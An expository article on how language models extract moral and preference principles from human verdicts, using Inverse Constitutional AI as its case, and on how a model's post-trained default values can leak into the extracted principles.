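# Language-model default values leaking into principles extracted from human verdicts

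## How language models turn verdicts into principles

In principle extraction, a large language model reads a set of human verdicts and writes, in ordinary sentences, general principles meant to explain or predict them. A verdict is one person's judgment on one case, such as "this act was wrong" or "the first answer is better". Researchers and companies collect many verdicts, mostly to train and rank AI systems, but the people who supply them seldom write down their reasons. A short list of principles would make such a collection easier to understand.

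Several principles usually fit the same verdicts, and a model's training makes it more likely to produce some of them than others. Part of the extracted list may therefore describe the model rather than the people who judged. Nobody seems to have measured this directly on moral verdicts, so the concern is based on how the extraction methods work and on experiments with other material.

### Six verdicts, three principles

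Suppose a human rater reads six invented stories, each about somebody who breaks a promise. The rater judges every time that breaking the promise was wrong and that keeping it would have been right.

1. Ana promised to drive a neighbour to a hospital appointment and went to the beach. The neighbour missed the appointment.
2. Ben promised to return a roofer's ladder by Friday and kept it to save himself a trip. The roofer lost a day's work.
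3. Carla promised to feed a friend's cat and didn't bother. The cat went hungry for two days.
4. Dev promised to repay a loan by the first of the month and bought a television. The lender paid a late fee on her rent.
5. Ewa promised to help her brother move house and went to a concert. He strained his back.
6. Farid promised to keep a colleague's illness private and told the office for a laugh. The colleague was embarrassed.

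All six verdicts fit the principle "keep promises". They also fit "avoid harm", because every breach left someone worse off, and "weigh everyone's interests fairly", because each time the promiser put a small pleasure or convenience ahead of something that mattered more to another person.

The three principles give different verdicts on other cases. Gita promised her dying father that she would visit his grave every year, but she stopped after three years. Nobody else alive knew of the promise. Stopping violated "keep promises" but not "avoid harm," because it hurt no one. Hugo left a friend waiting ten minutes in a café because he was helping a stranger out of a stalled car in heavy traffic. Being late counts against him under "keep promises," but helping the stranger counts for him under "weigh everyone's interests fairly."

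The six verdicts support all three principles equally, so they cannot determine which one a language model would report. Something else must, and the obvious candidate is the model's prior, meaning how likely it is to state a given principle before seeing any verdicts.

Much of that prior plausibly comes from post-training. A language model first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant using example answers and feedback, often a person's choice of the better of two answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a second model to those choices and use its scores as a reward. The finished assistant has default values, such as helpfulness, avoiding harm and balance, which it expresses when nothing in the prompt asks for others.

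Asking a model to choose between two texts without giving it any principles can reveal its defaults. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) did this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In another comparison, they had a model write its own principles for each pair of texts and then choose, without seeing the human raters' choices. One of these principles was that a good response should be "accurate, relevant, and provide clear and practical information". Principles written this way always followed the model's own learned preferences, and many resembled those the researchers extracted from real verdicts. The resemblance could mean that the model's values influenced the extraction, or simply that the raters liked accurate and practical answers.

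It is reasonable to guess that a model trained to avoid harm will extract "avoid harm" from the six stories about promises. But the model may just as well name promises, since they are the most obvious feature of every story.

### The objective and the five steps

Inverse Constitutional AI, or ICAI, is the method that Findeis and colleagues introduced for this task, and it shows the machinery clearly. The name plays on Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles (a constitution) and a model uses the list to give feedback during training. ICAI runs this backwards: it begins with the feedback and looks for the list. In formal terms it looks for

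$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\ \text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\ \}$$

Here *c* is a constitution and *n* is the largest number of principles it can contain, which is five in most of the experiments. *p*ₒ stands for the original verdicts, and *p*_M(*c*) for the verdicts a language model *M* gives with the constitution in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of cases in which the two sets of verdicts match.

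Two features of this formula matter for leakage. First, a constitution's score always depends on the model *M* that interprets it. Second, the formula has no term for the raters' reasons. In the promises example with *n* = 1, "keep promises", "avoid harm" and "weigh everyone's interests fairly" can each reach 100 per cent agreement, so the objective does not favour any of them. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) describes the problem as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, the older task of inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

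The algorithm approaches the objective in five steps.

In the **propose** step, a language model called the extractor reads one comparison at a time. Its prompt contains the text the rater chose and the text the rater rejected, with an instruction to list the most likely rules behind the choice, each in ten words or less. The verdicts constrain the model least at this step. From Ana's story alone, it could propose "keep promises", "avoid harm", "put health first" or "help your neighbours", and one verdict rules out none of them.

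The designers seem to have adjusted their prompts to counter the extracting model's tendencies. They found early on that a single prompt had trouble producing both favourable and unfavourable traits, so they added a second, which tells the model that the rater was looking for bad samples and asks for rules that pick out something bad. For work on individual users, they wrote a version that forbids generic rules such as "select the more useful sample". These changes are sensible, but asking for bad traits can also influence which principles the model proposes. In three of six runs on ordinary human comparisons of chatbot answers, the constitution included a principle in favour of verbose or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the raters consciously followed this rule. The prompt may partly explain its unflattering wording, although the principle also had to pass the later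 test against the verdicts.

The extractor handles each comparison separately, so it writes nearly the same principle many times. The algorithm converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and clusters the embeddings into *k* groups.

The method then samples one principle at random from each group. "Keep promises" and "honour your commitments" would probably land in the same group, so only one would go forward. This limits the influence of the extractor's prior, since a principle it wrote forty times in the same words gets only one place. An idea that it phrased in many different ways could still fill several groups. Findeis and colleagues also warn that if the number of groups, *k*, is too small, a good principle may never be tested.

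In the testing step, a model reads each comparison again along with a batch of the surviving principles. For each principle, it states which of the two texts the principle favours, or that the principle does not apply. The prompt requires a vote on every principle, even when the model is unsure. The algorithm compares these votes with the rater's verdicts and counts how often each principle was right, wrong or not applicable. A principle's coverage is the share of cases to which it applies.

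**Filter and rank.** The algorithm drops principles that do not help reproduce the verdicts. By default, it also drops any with coverage below 10 per cent. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top *n*.

This last rule can rank a broad principle above a narrow one that is far more reliable where it applies. Among 100 verdicts, a broad principle that applies to 90 and is right in 54 scores 54 − 36 = 18, while a narrow principle that applies to 15 and is right in 14 scores 14 − 1 = 13. A principle that applies to only eight cases is dropped even if it is right in all eight. Broad principles can therefore reach the top of the list because of the scoring rule, regardless of anyone's values, so a list full of them is weak evidence that the extractor preferred them.

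To check the finished constitution, a model tries to reproduce verdicts from it, preferably ones not used in the extraction. The share of verdicts it reproduces is called the reconstruction accuracy.

### Where the model's own values can enter

A language model's default values can enter at steps other than extraction. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a discoverer, an annotator and an executor. The discoverer is the extractor. The annotator, or applying model, decides which verdict a given principle favours in a given case. The executor turns the votes of several principles, or the constitution as a whole, into one final verdict. A single language model can fill all three roles, so it is easy to forget that they are separate.

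The extractor's default values enter when it proposes principles, and no later step can restore a principle it never wrote down. If it responds to all six promise stories with some version of "avoid harm", then "keep promises" is never tested, and the final list will look well supported because "avoid harm" does fit. Clifford and colleagues try to keep the extractor close to the data with a prompt that demands principles grounded in the contrast between the two texts, "not just general writing advice". An instruction like this can discourage stock phrases, but the extractor still can't learn from it which of several well-grounded contrasts influenced the rater.

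An annotator model's values affect how it interprets the words in a principle. In one case, Farid embarrassed a colleague. If the model counts embarrassment as harm, "avoid harm" gets six correct votes out of six. If the model defines harm more narrowly, it answers that the principle does not apply, and the score falls to five, one behind "keep promises". The ranking changes because the model reads "harm" differently, even though the verdicts and the wording of the principle are the same.

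Prompts can give a model's default values more influence. The annotator prompt in Clifford and colleagues' study describes the job as applying "general quality criteria", allows the answer "None" only where a rule cannot apply, and tells the model to choose the text that "fits better overall" when in doubt. These instructions have a good practical purpose, since a principle that rarely yields a vote is of little use. But a model told to choose the text that "fits better overall" may fall back on its general sense of which text is better, and much of that sense comes from post-training.

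The executor's role begins when principles conflict. Suppose a constitution contains both "keep promises" and "avoid harm", and a new case concerns a man who kept his promise to lend his car to a friend who had been drinking. The two principles support opposite verdicts, and the constitution doesn't rank them. Clifford and colleagues compare several ways to resolve such conflicts. A majority vote counts the principles on each side (here it is a tie, and their rule for ties is to pick whichever option comes first). A priority vote follows the applicable principle with the best record on the training verdicts. Small decision trees can learn a rule from the votes. A language model can also read the whole constitution and answer directly, in which case, they write, it can "resolve conflicts using its own background preferences".

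ICAI normally takes the last route. Findeis and colleagues recognised the risk and wrote two versions of the prompt. Both tell the model to choose at random where the rules do not apply, and the version for individual users also tells it not to follow its own opinion. They describe the more general version as relying on what the model has learned about human preferences to fill gaps in the constitution. That is reasonable for predicting verdicts, but it is a problem for finding out what the raters valued, because the gap-filling raises reconstruction accuracy and the gain is credited to the constitution.

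A language model's default values can do different kinds of damage depending on its role. The extractor and the applying model together determine which principles end up on an ICAI list. The executor is used only after the list is complete, so its values don't change the wording of the principles, but they do affect how good that wording looks. A language-model executor can reach high reconstruction accuracy even when the list explains little.

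### What counts as leakage

Leakage is the part of an extracted list of principles that comes from the extracting model's prior and would stay on the list if the verdicts were different. One way to look for it is to change the verdicts, rerun the extraction with the same model and prompts, and see which principles are still there.

Suppose the extractor reported "avoid harm" for the six promises, and we then add verdicts that distinguish keeping promises from avoiding harm. The rater condemns Gita, whose broken promise hurt nobody, approves of the man who lent his car, and judges a dozen similar cases the same way. "Avoid harm" now describes this rater poorly. If the extractor replaces it with "keep promises", the list depends on the verdicts. If "avoid harm" stays at the top, it has leaked from the model's defaults.

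Reversing every verdict is a cruder change. Given the six stories with the verdicts flipped, an extractor might report "choose the act that causes harm". The principle's direction has changed with the verdicts, but its topic is still harm, even though a principle about promises would have fit the verdicts equally well. A reversal can therefore show that the extractor is using the verdicts, but not whether its prior determined the topic.

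The test and filter steps of ICAI offer some protection. A definite principle that the new verdicts contradict will collect wrong votes and drop out. Vague principles are harder to catch. "Weigh everyone's interests fairly" could survive almost any change of verdicts if the model applying it interprets fairness loosely. That model could count Gita's father's interest in being remembered, or the friend's interest in getting the car, to make the principle fit whichever verdict was given, and the principle would collect no wrong votes. Leakage that gets past a filter will probably take the form of a flexible phrase that one model proposes and a similar model interprets loosely.

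A generic principle can still be correct. Many people do judge acts by the harm they cause, and an accurate extractor should report "avoid harm" for them, even if it sounds like a model default. The test is whether the extractor would drop the principle if the raters had judged differently. If it would not, the principle may still describe the actual raters correctly, but only by coincidence, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct in a room at 20 degrees.

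Findeis and colleagues report a measurement close to this comparison. They had the model GPT-4o-mini apply the principle of selecting the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information", which is similar to an assistant's default of balance, to several collections of human verdicts on chatbot answers. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about value-laden and controversial topics, the model's choices matched 58 per cent of the verdicts to which the principle applied. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, they matched 41 per cent, which is below chance. So the principle's similarity to a default did not guarantee that it would pass the test step. The comparison is rough because the collections differ in their questions and answers as well as their raters, and it covers only the testing of a principle that the extractor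 had already proposed.

A principle can also pass the counterfactual test without being anyone's reason for a verdict. If detailed answers tend to be long, a rater who wants detail will produce verdicts that support "choose the longer answer", and that principle will appear or disappear as the verdicts change, as it should. Findeis and colleagues stress that their method shows a correlation between principles and verdicts and cannot show that raters used the principles. Findeis later called for datasets in which raters declare their own constitutions, so that researchers could compare the extracted principles with the declared ones. Such data would also help with leakage, though people are not always right about their own reasons.

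### Why chatbot answers hide the problem

ICAI's developers tested it mainly on verdicts about chatbot answers, which make it unusually hard to tell where a principle came from. The raters were choosing the better of an assistant's answers, and post-training teaches a model to give the answers such raters choose. If "be helpful" appears in the constitution, the extractor may have inferred it from the verdicts or written it by default, and the constitution would be the same either way.

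The overlap is clearest in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. In one half, raters picked the more helpful of two responses. In the other half, made up of conversations designed to provoke harmful replies, they picked the less harmful one. Raters were instructed to judge by helpfulness and harm, so an extractor that reports those principles is correct, but it would have been correct even without seeing the verdicts.

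AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons each judged by four raters, is less explicit, but Findeis and colleagues think its verdicts are probably very similar to the preferences developers had used to fine-tune their models. GPT-4o's results support this. With no constitution, it matched about 73 per cent of the majority verdicts on unseen comparisons, and with an extracted constitution about 68 per cent. When a model can do that well on its defaults, a good score for a constitution full of those defaults is very little evidence of where they came from. Findeis and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is most useful as a test when the constitution is unrelated to the opinions a model has absorbed, or goes against them.

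## Why many principles fit and the model's prior picks one

When two principles fit the same verdicts equally well, a reasoner who follows probability theory prefers the one that seemed more likely at the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, gives the strength of that preference and the number of verdicts needed to overturn it.

### Bayes' rule for principles

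Let *A* and *B* be two principles and *D* the verdicts. Once a reasoner has read the verdicts, the odds between the principles become

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the prior odds. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the verdicts are under each principle. If both principles predict every verdict equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The six promise stories give a likelihood ratio of 1 for "avoid harm" and "keep promises". Adding six thousand more stories in which every broken promise hurts somebody would not change the odds.

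Suppose an extractor starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of its default, "avoid harm", and the rater carelessly gives one verdict in ten against their own principle. The rater condemns Gita, who stopped visiting her father's grave and hurt nobody. That verdict has a probability of 0.9 if the rater follows "keep promises" and 0.1 if the rater follows "avoid harm", so it divides the odds in favour of "avoid harm" by 9, to about 5.6 to 1. A second verdict of the same kind makes the odds 81 to 50 in favour of "keep promises".

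In general, the number of separating verdicts needed to overturn a prior is the smallest whole number *n* for which

$$n>\frac{\ln(\text{prior odds})}{w\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

Here ε is the share of careless verdicts and *w* is the weight the reasoner gives to evidence, with *w* = 1 under Bayes' rule. An extractor that gives evidence only a fifth of its proper weight multiplies the odds by about 1.55 per verdict instead of 9, so it needs nine verdicts instead of two. Careless raters also raise the number needed, to five if 30 per cent of verdicts are careless and the evidence gets full weight. A stronger prior has a smaller effect because it enters through a logarithm. Squaring the prior odds to 2,500 to 1 only raises the number needed from two to four.

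These numbers are small, but they include only verdicts that separate the two principles. Such verdicts are uncommon because a broken promise usually hurts somebody. If one verdict in a hundred separates "keep promises" from "avoid harm", a collection needs about 200 verdicts to contain two that do, and every careless verdict in the wrong direction cancels a good one.

ICAI's extractor proposes principles from one comparison at a time, which makes the prior harder to overcome. After a single separating verdict, even a perfect Bayesian with this prior would still favour "avoid harm" by more than five to one. ICAI compensates by asking for several principles per comparison and counting votes later. Findeis and colleagues also tried showing the extractor five comparisons at once, but reconstruction accuracy rose in only two of their four test settings and fell in the other two.

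### How closely language models follow the rule

A language model only approximates a Bayesian reasoner, and researchers disagree about how closely. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips. The models' predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule, and their errors came mainly from poor priors rather than faulty updating. An extractor that behaved like this would give up a mistaken default once it had seen enough verdicts that separate the candidate principles.

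Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found much weaker updating. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "reading social observers". The researchers measured how much this evidence changed a model's odds between the two authors and compared that with the change Bayes' rule required, given how likely the model thought the evidence was under each author. On average, the models they list made between 0.295 and 0.482 of the required change in log odds. With weights in that range, overturning the 50 to 1 prior would take between four and seven separating verdicts. The weight of one fifth in the example above is lower than any they measured.

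Imran and colleagues suspect that part of the shortfall came from their materials, because the models assigned far lower probability to the evidence sentences than to the names. They also tested only models without post-training, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters, whereas extraction methods use larger, post-trained models.

Using a larger model may not help. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chat models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. It gave each model 64 coin flips, then added new ones, and calculated how many new flips the original 64 were worth. For a perfect Bayesian, the answer is 64. The models' figures ranged from 20 to 53 when they read the flips as a sequence, and from 9 to 151 when they read only a summary of the totals. With the summary, the largest models did no better than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the counts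 in its reasoning, the figures ranged from 58 to 67. So an extractor might give the same verdicts very different weight depending on whether it reads them one by one or as a tally.

Models can also overreact. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that when a model received advice contradicting its first answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as an ideal observer's would. An extractor that overreacts this way might drop its default after one contrary verdict. None of these experiments used moral principles, and together they don't support a single value of *w*.

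### How post-training sharpens a prior

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model so that it earns a high reward without drifting too far from the model they started with. A number β sets the balance, and a larger β means a weaker pull back toward the starting model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the ideal solution to this problem. Each response *y*, with reward *r*(*y*), gets the new probability

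$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{old}}(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}\times e^{\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}$$

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to state "avoid harm" and "keep promises", β is 10, and the reward for "avoid harm" is higher by 0.5. The odds in favor of "avoid harm" become *e*⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1.

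A gap of 0.5 requires only modest agreement among raters. Developers often convert choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers *A* to *B* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−gap)), so a gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer *A* about 62 per cent of the time. That 62 to 38 majority becomes a ratio of 148 to 1 in the model's output, and even a 55 to 45 majority becomes about 7 to 1. Dierking and colleagues warn more generally that a slight majority among raters can turn into a strong preference in the model.

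If 10 per cent of verdicts were careless and the extractor gave evidence full weight, three separating verdicts would overturn the new odds, large as they are. At a fifth of that weight, it would take twelve. When the model starts from even odds, the logarithm of the new odds is β times the reward gap, so doubling β roughly doubles the number of verdicts needed. Sharpening therefore does the most damage where separating verdicts are rare or the extractor gives them little weight.

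The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training only approaches. A larger gap in the argument is that post-training rewards whole chatbot answers. Raters who preferred a cautious answer about medicines never scored a model for saying "avoid harm" after reading six stories about promises. The formula therefore yields a prior over principles only if a preference for certain answers carries over to the principles behind them, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

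### A preference for familiar wording

Raters may also reward familiar wording regardless of the values it expresses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read.

They model a rater's reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under a base model (a model before post-training). If α is zero, familiarity adds nothing to the reward. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Answers with higher probability under a base model tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model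 and 0.65 with another.

Part of α may reflect real quality rather than bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often predictable.

When *Verbalized Sampling* puts this reward into the formula for post-training, the old probability gains an exponent:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(y)},\qquad \gamma=1+\alpha\beta$$

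(Zhang and colleagues write 1 + α/β, because their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) With α = 0.57 and β = 10, γ is 6.7, and a response that was twice as likely as another becomes about 104 times as likely. This figure is only a rough guide, because they estimated α from the average predictability per token, or word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Typicality bias leaves equally likely responses equally likely, however large γ is, because it only magnifies preferences the base model already had. A difference in true reward can create new ones.

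Principles that explain the verdicts equally well are roughly tied in true usefulness, so familiarity can decide which one the model picks. It may pick "avoid harm", a common phrase, over "a promise to the dead binds as much as a promise to the living", even though the latter may more precisely describe a rater who condemned Gita. "Keep promises" is as familiar as "avoid harm", so this bias gives no reason to expect the model to prefer either. The bias disfavors exact and unusual principles of every kind, and it could produce a list of platitudes even if post-training had given the model no moral leanings.

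The effect may be stronger in the model that extracts principles than in the model that applies them. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges other texts. If the same holds for principles, the extracting model would propose too many stock phrases, but the applying model would not favour them much when it votes.

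### Measuring a model's prior

The 50 to 1 prior in the example is invented. Psychologists have a method for estimating people's real priors, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted it for GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

In one task, researchers told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, presented it as another man's age, and asked again. They ran 100 of these chains, each twelve rounds long. Each prediction combines the age in the question with the model's prior beliefs about lifespans. Those beliefs shape every answer, while the starting age matters less each round. If the model samples its answers according to Bayes' rule, the distribution of its predictions eventually matches its prior exactly.

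Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's priors resembled people's for the strength of causes, the bias of coins, and everyday quantities such as film takings and baking times. For causes and coins, they could compare the two only by eye, from published graphs. They also tested whether the recovered priors for causes could predict new judgments by GPT-4. For causes that prevent an effect, predictions based on the recovered prior correlated with the model's judgments at 0.79, against 0.72 for a flat prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, the gain was tiny, 0.86 against 0.85.

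Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed how the method can go wrong. In the coin task, most of GPT-4's chains ended near "always heads" or "always tails", which would be a strange belief about coins. Cui and Yu point out that a model with no prior could also produce this pattern. If it sees 7 heads in 10 flips and predicts 70 per cent heads, the next 10 simulated flips might give 8 heads, and the 10 after that might give 9. Once a chain reaches 10 heads or none, it can never leave.

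Starting the chains from different values tests whether they reveal a real prior. A real prior should give the same final distribution each time, whereas a model that copies the observed share of heads will end at "always heads" more often when it starts with more heads. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coins, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with predictions centred on 50 per cent heads. On lifespans, every model tested gave consistent results. The method can therefore work, but researchers have to check it for each model and task.

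Neither team tried this with moral principles. One version might show an extractor some verdicts, ask it for one principle, generate new verdicts from that principle, and repeat. The principles that kept appearing at the end of many chains, whatever verdicts the chains started with, would be the ones the extractor favours. Generating the verdicts is the hard part. A simple formula can produce coin flips from a stated bias, but only a person or another model can work out what "weigh everyone's interests fairly" implies about Hugo and the stalled car, and that model's own values would affect the measurement.

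### Principles that nobody proposes

An extractor that sampled principles according to their probabilities would state a principle with 50 to 1 odds against it about once in 51 calls. Later votes can help that principle only if at least one call produces it.

If a principle has probability *p* of appearing in each call, the chance that it appears at least once in *N* independent calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Over 100 calls, a principle with a 1 per cent chance per call appears at least once 63 per cent of the time. A principle with a 0.1 per cent chance appears about 10 per cent of the time, and would need about 3,000 calls to reach 95 per cent. In their main experiments on AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues extracted each constitution from 65 comparisons with two prompts per comparison, or 130 calls. Over that many calls, the two principles would appear at least once 73 and 12 per cent of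 the time, respectively.

Such low probabilities are plausible. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, concluded that a model's prior is the main source of the hypotheses it proposes in several practical tasks. Repeating a call may also help less than the formula implies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. An extractor that behaved this way would keep returning the principle its prior favours.

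ICAI has some protection because each call contains a different comparison, and a single revealing case can make a rare principle obvious. Suppose the extractor has a 0.1 per cent chance of proposing "keep promises" for each of 99 stories, but a 60 per cent chance for Gita's story. Including Gita's story raises the overall chance that the principle appears from about 10 to 64 per cent. The principles most at risk are those that no single case reveals. For example, a rater might forgive broken promises only when the promiser apologised. An extractor could notice this only by comparing several stories, which ICAI's extractor normally doesn't do.

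When Findeis and colleagues removed the later testing and filtering steps, reconstruction accuracy fell in all four of their settings. In the two where the verdicts went against the model's own preferences, it was no better than guessing. The extractor's raw proposals were thus a poor guide to those verdicts, and much of the correction came from the votes. This was possible because the extractor had proposed at least some principles that fitted the verdicts.

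### How ranking favours broad principles

In the earlier example with 100 verdicts, ICAI's ranking rule put a broad principle (54 right, 36 wrong, +18) above a narrow one (14 right, 1 wrong, +13). Bayes' rule would reverse that order. Suppose each principle predicts verdicts at its observed success rate where it applies and at 50% where it does not. The full set of 100 verdicts is then about 136 times as probable under the narrow principle as under the broad one, because getting 14 right out of 15 by chance is much less likely than getting 54 right out of 90.

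If a principle applies to a share *c* of the verdicts and is right in a share *a* of those, its score per 100 verdicts is 100 × *c* × (2*a* − 1). Even a perfect principle must apply to more than 18 per cent of the cases to beat the broad one's 18 points. The scores below are for two principles about style, calculated from the coverage and accuracy that Findeis and colleagues report on real verdicts. One principle favours the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity", and the other favours a numbered list.

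| Verdicts | Lengthy answer: coverage, accuracy | Score per 100 | Numbered list: coverage, accuracy | Score per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 80.4%, 52.2% | +3.5 | 12.2%, 73.4% | +5.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 97.1%, 57.1% | +13.8 | 45.5%, 62.3% | +11.2 |
| PRISM | 96.9%, 57.7% | +14.9 | 17.7%, 71.6% | +7.6 |

The principle about lists is more accurate in all three collections, but it ranks lower in two of them because it applies to fewer cases. The broad principle ranks lower only on AlpacaEval, where it does barely better than chance.

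The rule makes sense for reconstruction, since a constitution of five principles cannot reproduce many verdicts if each applies to only a few. It is less suited to finding out what raters care about. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that social and cultural biases often affect small parts of a dataset, and that finding them would require looking further down the list for principles that predict particular subsets well.

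When a broad principle ranks high because of the ranking rule, that is not leakage, because its place on the list still depends on the verdicts. If ten of the broad principle's 54 right votes became wrong, its score would fall from +18 to −2, and the filter would remove it.

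## Tests on verdicts built from known principles

Researchers can test an extractor by choosing principles, producing verdicts that follow them, and checking whether the extractor recovers them. If the chosen principles conflict with the language model's default values, researchers can also measure how much those defaults interfere.

### Three sets of thirty pairs

Findeis and colleagues built three sets of verdicts for ICAI in this way. Each has 30 pairs of texts, ten for each of three principles.

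- The **agreeing** set follows principles that chatbots already favour: truthful over false answers, helpful over useless ones, polite over impolite ones.
- The **opposing** set contains the same pairs with every verdict flipped.
- The **unrelated** set prefers cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream.

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the texts and did all the extracting and judging. The contrasts between paired texts are obvious. In the pairs about truth, one text names the capital of the United States and the other gives a made-up reason why the capital is Paris. In the pairs about politeness, one text answers a request for help cheerfully and the other answers it grudgingly.

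The table shows the share of verdicts the model reproduced, averaged over six runs. The middle column shows the comparison described earlier, in which a model writes its own principles for each pair without seeing the verdicts.

| Set | No constitution | Principles written without verdicts | Extracted constitution (lowest to highest run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 100% | 100% | 92% (83–100%) |
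| Opposing | 0% | 0% | 84% (73–100%) |
| Unrelated | 38% | 39% | 87% (73–97%) |

On the opposing set, principles that came only from the model's defaults reproduced none of the verdicts, while extracted principles reproduced 84 per cent. An extractor that always reported its defaults could not have done this, so the strongest version of the leakage claim is false, at least for verdicts this clear. But the scores come from the same 30 pairs that the extractor had read, so they don't show how well the principles would predict new verdicts.

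### What the lists contained

For each set, Findeis and colleagues print the best, median and worst of the six constitutions, with five principles in each. Under the best opposing list, the model should select the response that "lacks enthusiasm" and the one that "provides inaccurate information". The agreeing lists contain many principles that favour accuracy, helpfulness or politeness, but none of the 15 principles in the three opposing lists does.

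The defaults may still have affected what the opposing lists leave out. All three agreeing lists mention factual correctness, but only one of the three opposing lists mentions factual error. The other two are about vagueness, reluctance and lack of enthusiasm, although one third of the verdicts favoured a false answer. Perhaps GPT-3.5-Turbo seldom proposed "choose the false answer", or perhaps the later steps discarded it. With only three lists of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

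The prompts also helped the extractor. ICAI's extra prompt for bad traits comes close to describing the opposing set. When Findeis and colleagues used a single neutral prompt instead, accuracy fell from 84 to 63 per cent on the opposing set, but by only three points on the agreeing set and four or five on the unrelated set. This pattern would be expected if GPT-3.5-Turbo needed prompting to write unflattering principles, though results on the opposing set varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is very uncertain.

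The unrelated set tests whether the extractor's topics come from the texts and verdicts or from its defaults. Flipping cannot test this, because a flipped list can keep the default topics and change only their direction. Cats and ice cream are not among an assistant's usual values, but the three printed lists contain principles such as "features a cat instead of a dog" and "offers a citrus flavor option". None concern helpfulness, accuracy or harm, so the topics here clearly came from the texts and verdicts.

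The paper's description of one rule probably has the colours the wrong way round. The stated rule was green over blue, but two of the three extracted lists favour blue and none mentions green. This is probably not an error by the extractor, because the best list reproduced 29 of the 30 verdicts. If the verdicts had favoured green, a model following that list should have got the ten colour pairs wrong.

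The worst unrelated list shows a different problem. It mentions lemon only as an example of a flavour, and it recommends the response that "suggests a tangy treat for refreshment". If the texts praised lemon for being refreshing, "choose the refreshing one" would fit those ten verdicts about as well as "choose lemon". The two principles would give different verdicts on a refreshing raspberry sorbet. This is the same ambiguity as in the promise stories, although it has nothing to do with an assistant's default values, and it appeared even in data designed to have one obvious answer.

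### Reversing real verdicts

Findeis and colleagues also flipped the majority human verdict on each pair in AlpacaEval. In each of six runs, GPT-4o extracted a constitution from 65 pairs, and then GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo each used it to judge 65 new pairs. A larger version used all 648 pairs, half for extraction and half for testing.

They tested whether the constitutions worked for other models by giving the one that had done best on its training pairs to two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. The last three rows of the table are for this single constitution.

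| Model using the constitution | New pairs | Without constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 27% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 324 | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 324 | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, best constitution | 65 | 26% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus, best constitution | 65 | 24% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, best constitution | 65 | 37% | 60% |

GPT-4o extracted principles opposed to its own defaults and followed them on pairs it had not seen. With the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below chance in the small test and only slightly above it in the large one. GPT-4o could use these constitutions, so they must have contained useful information. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore failed at applying the principles rather than at proposing them.

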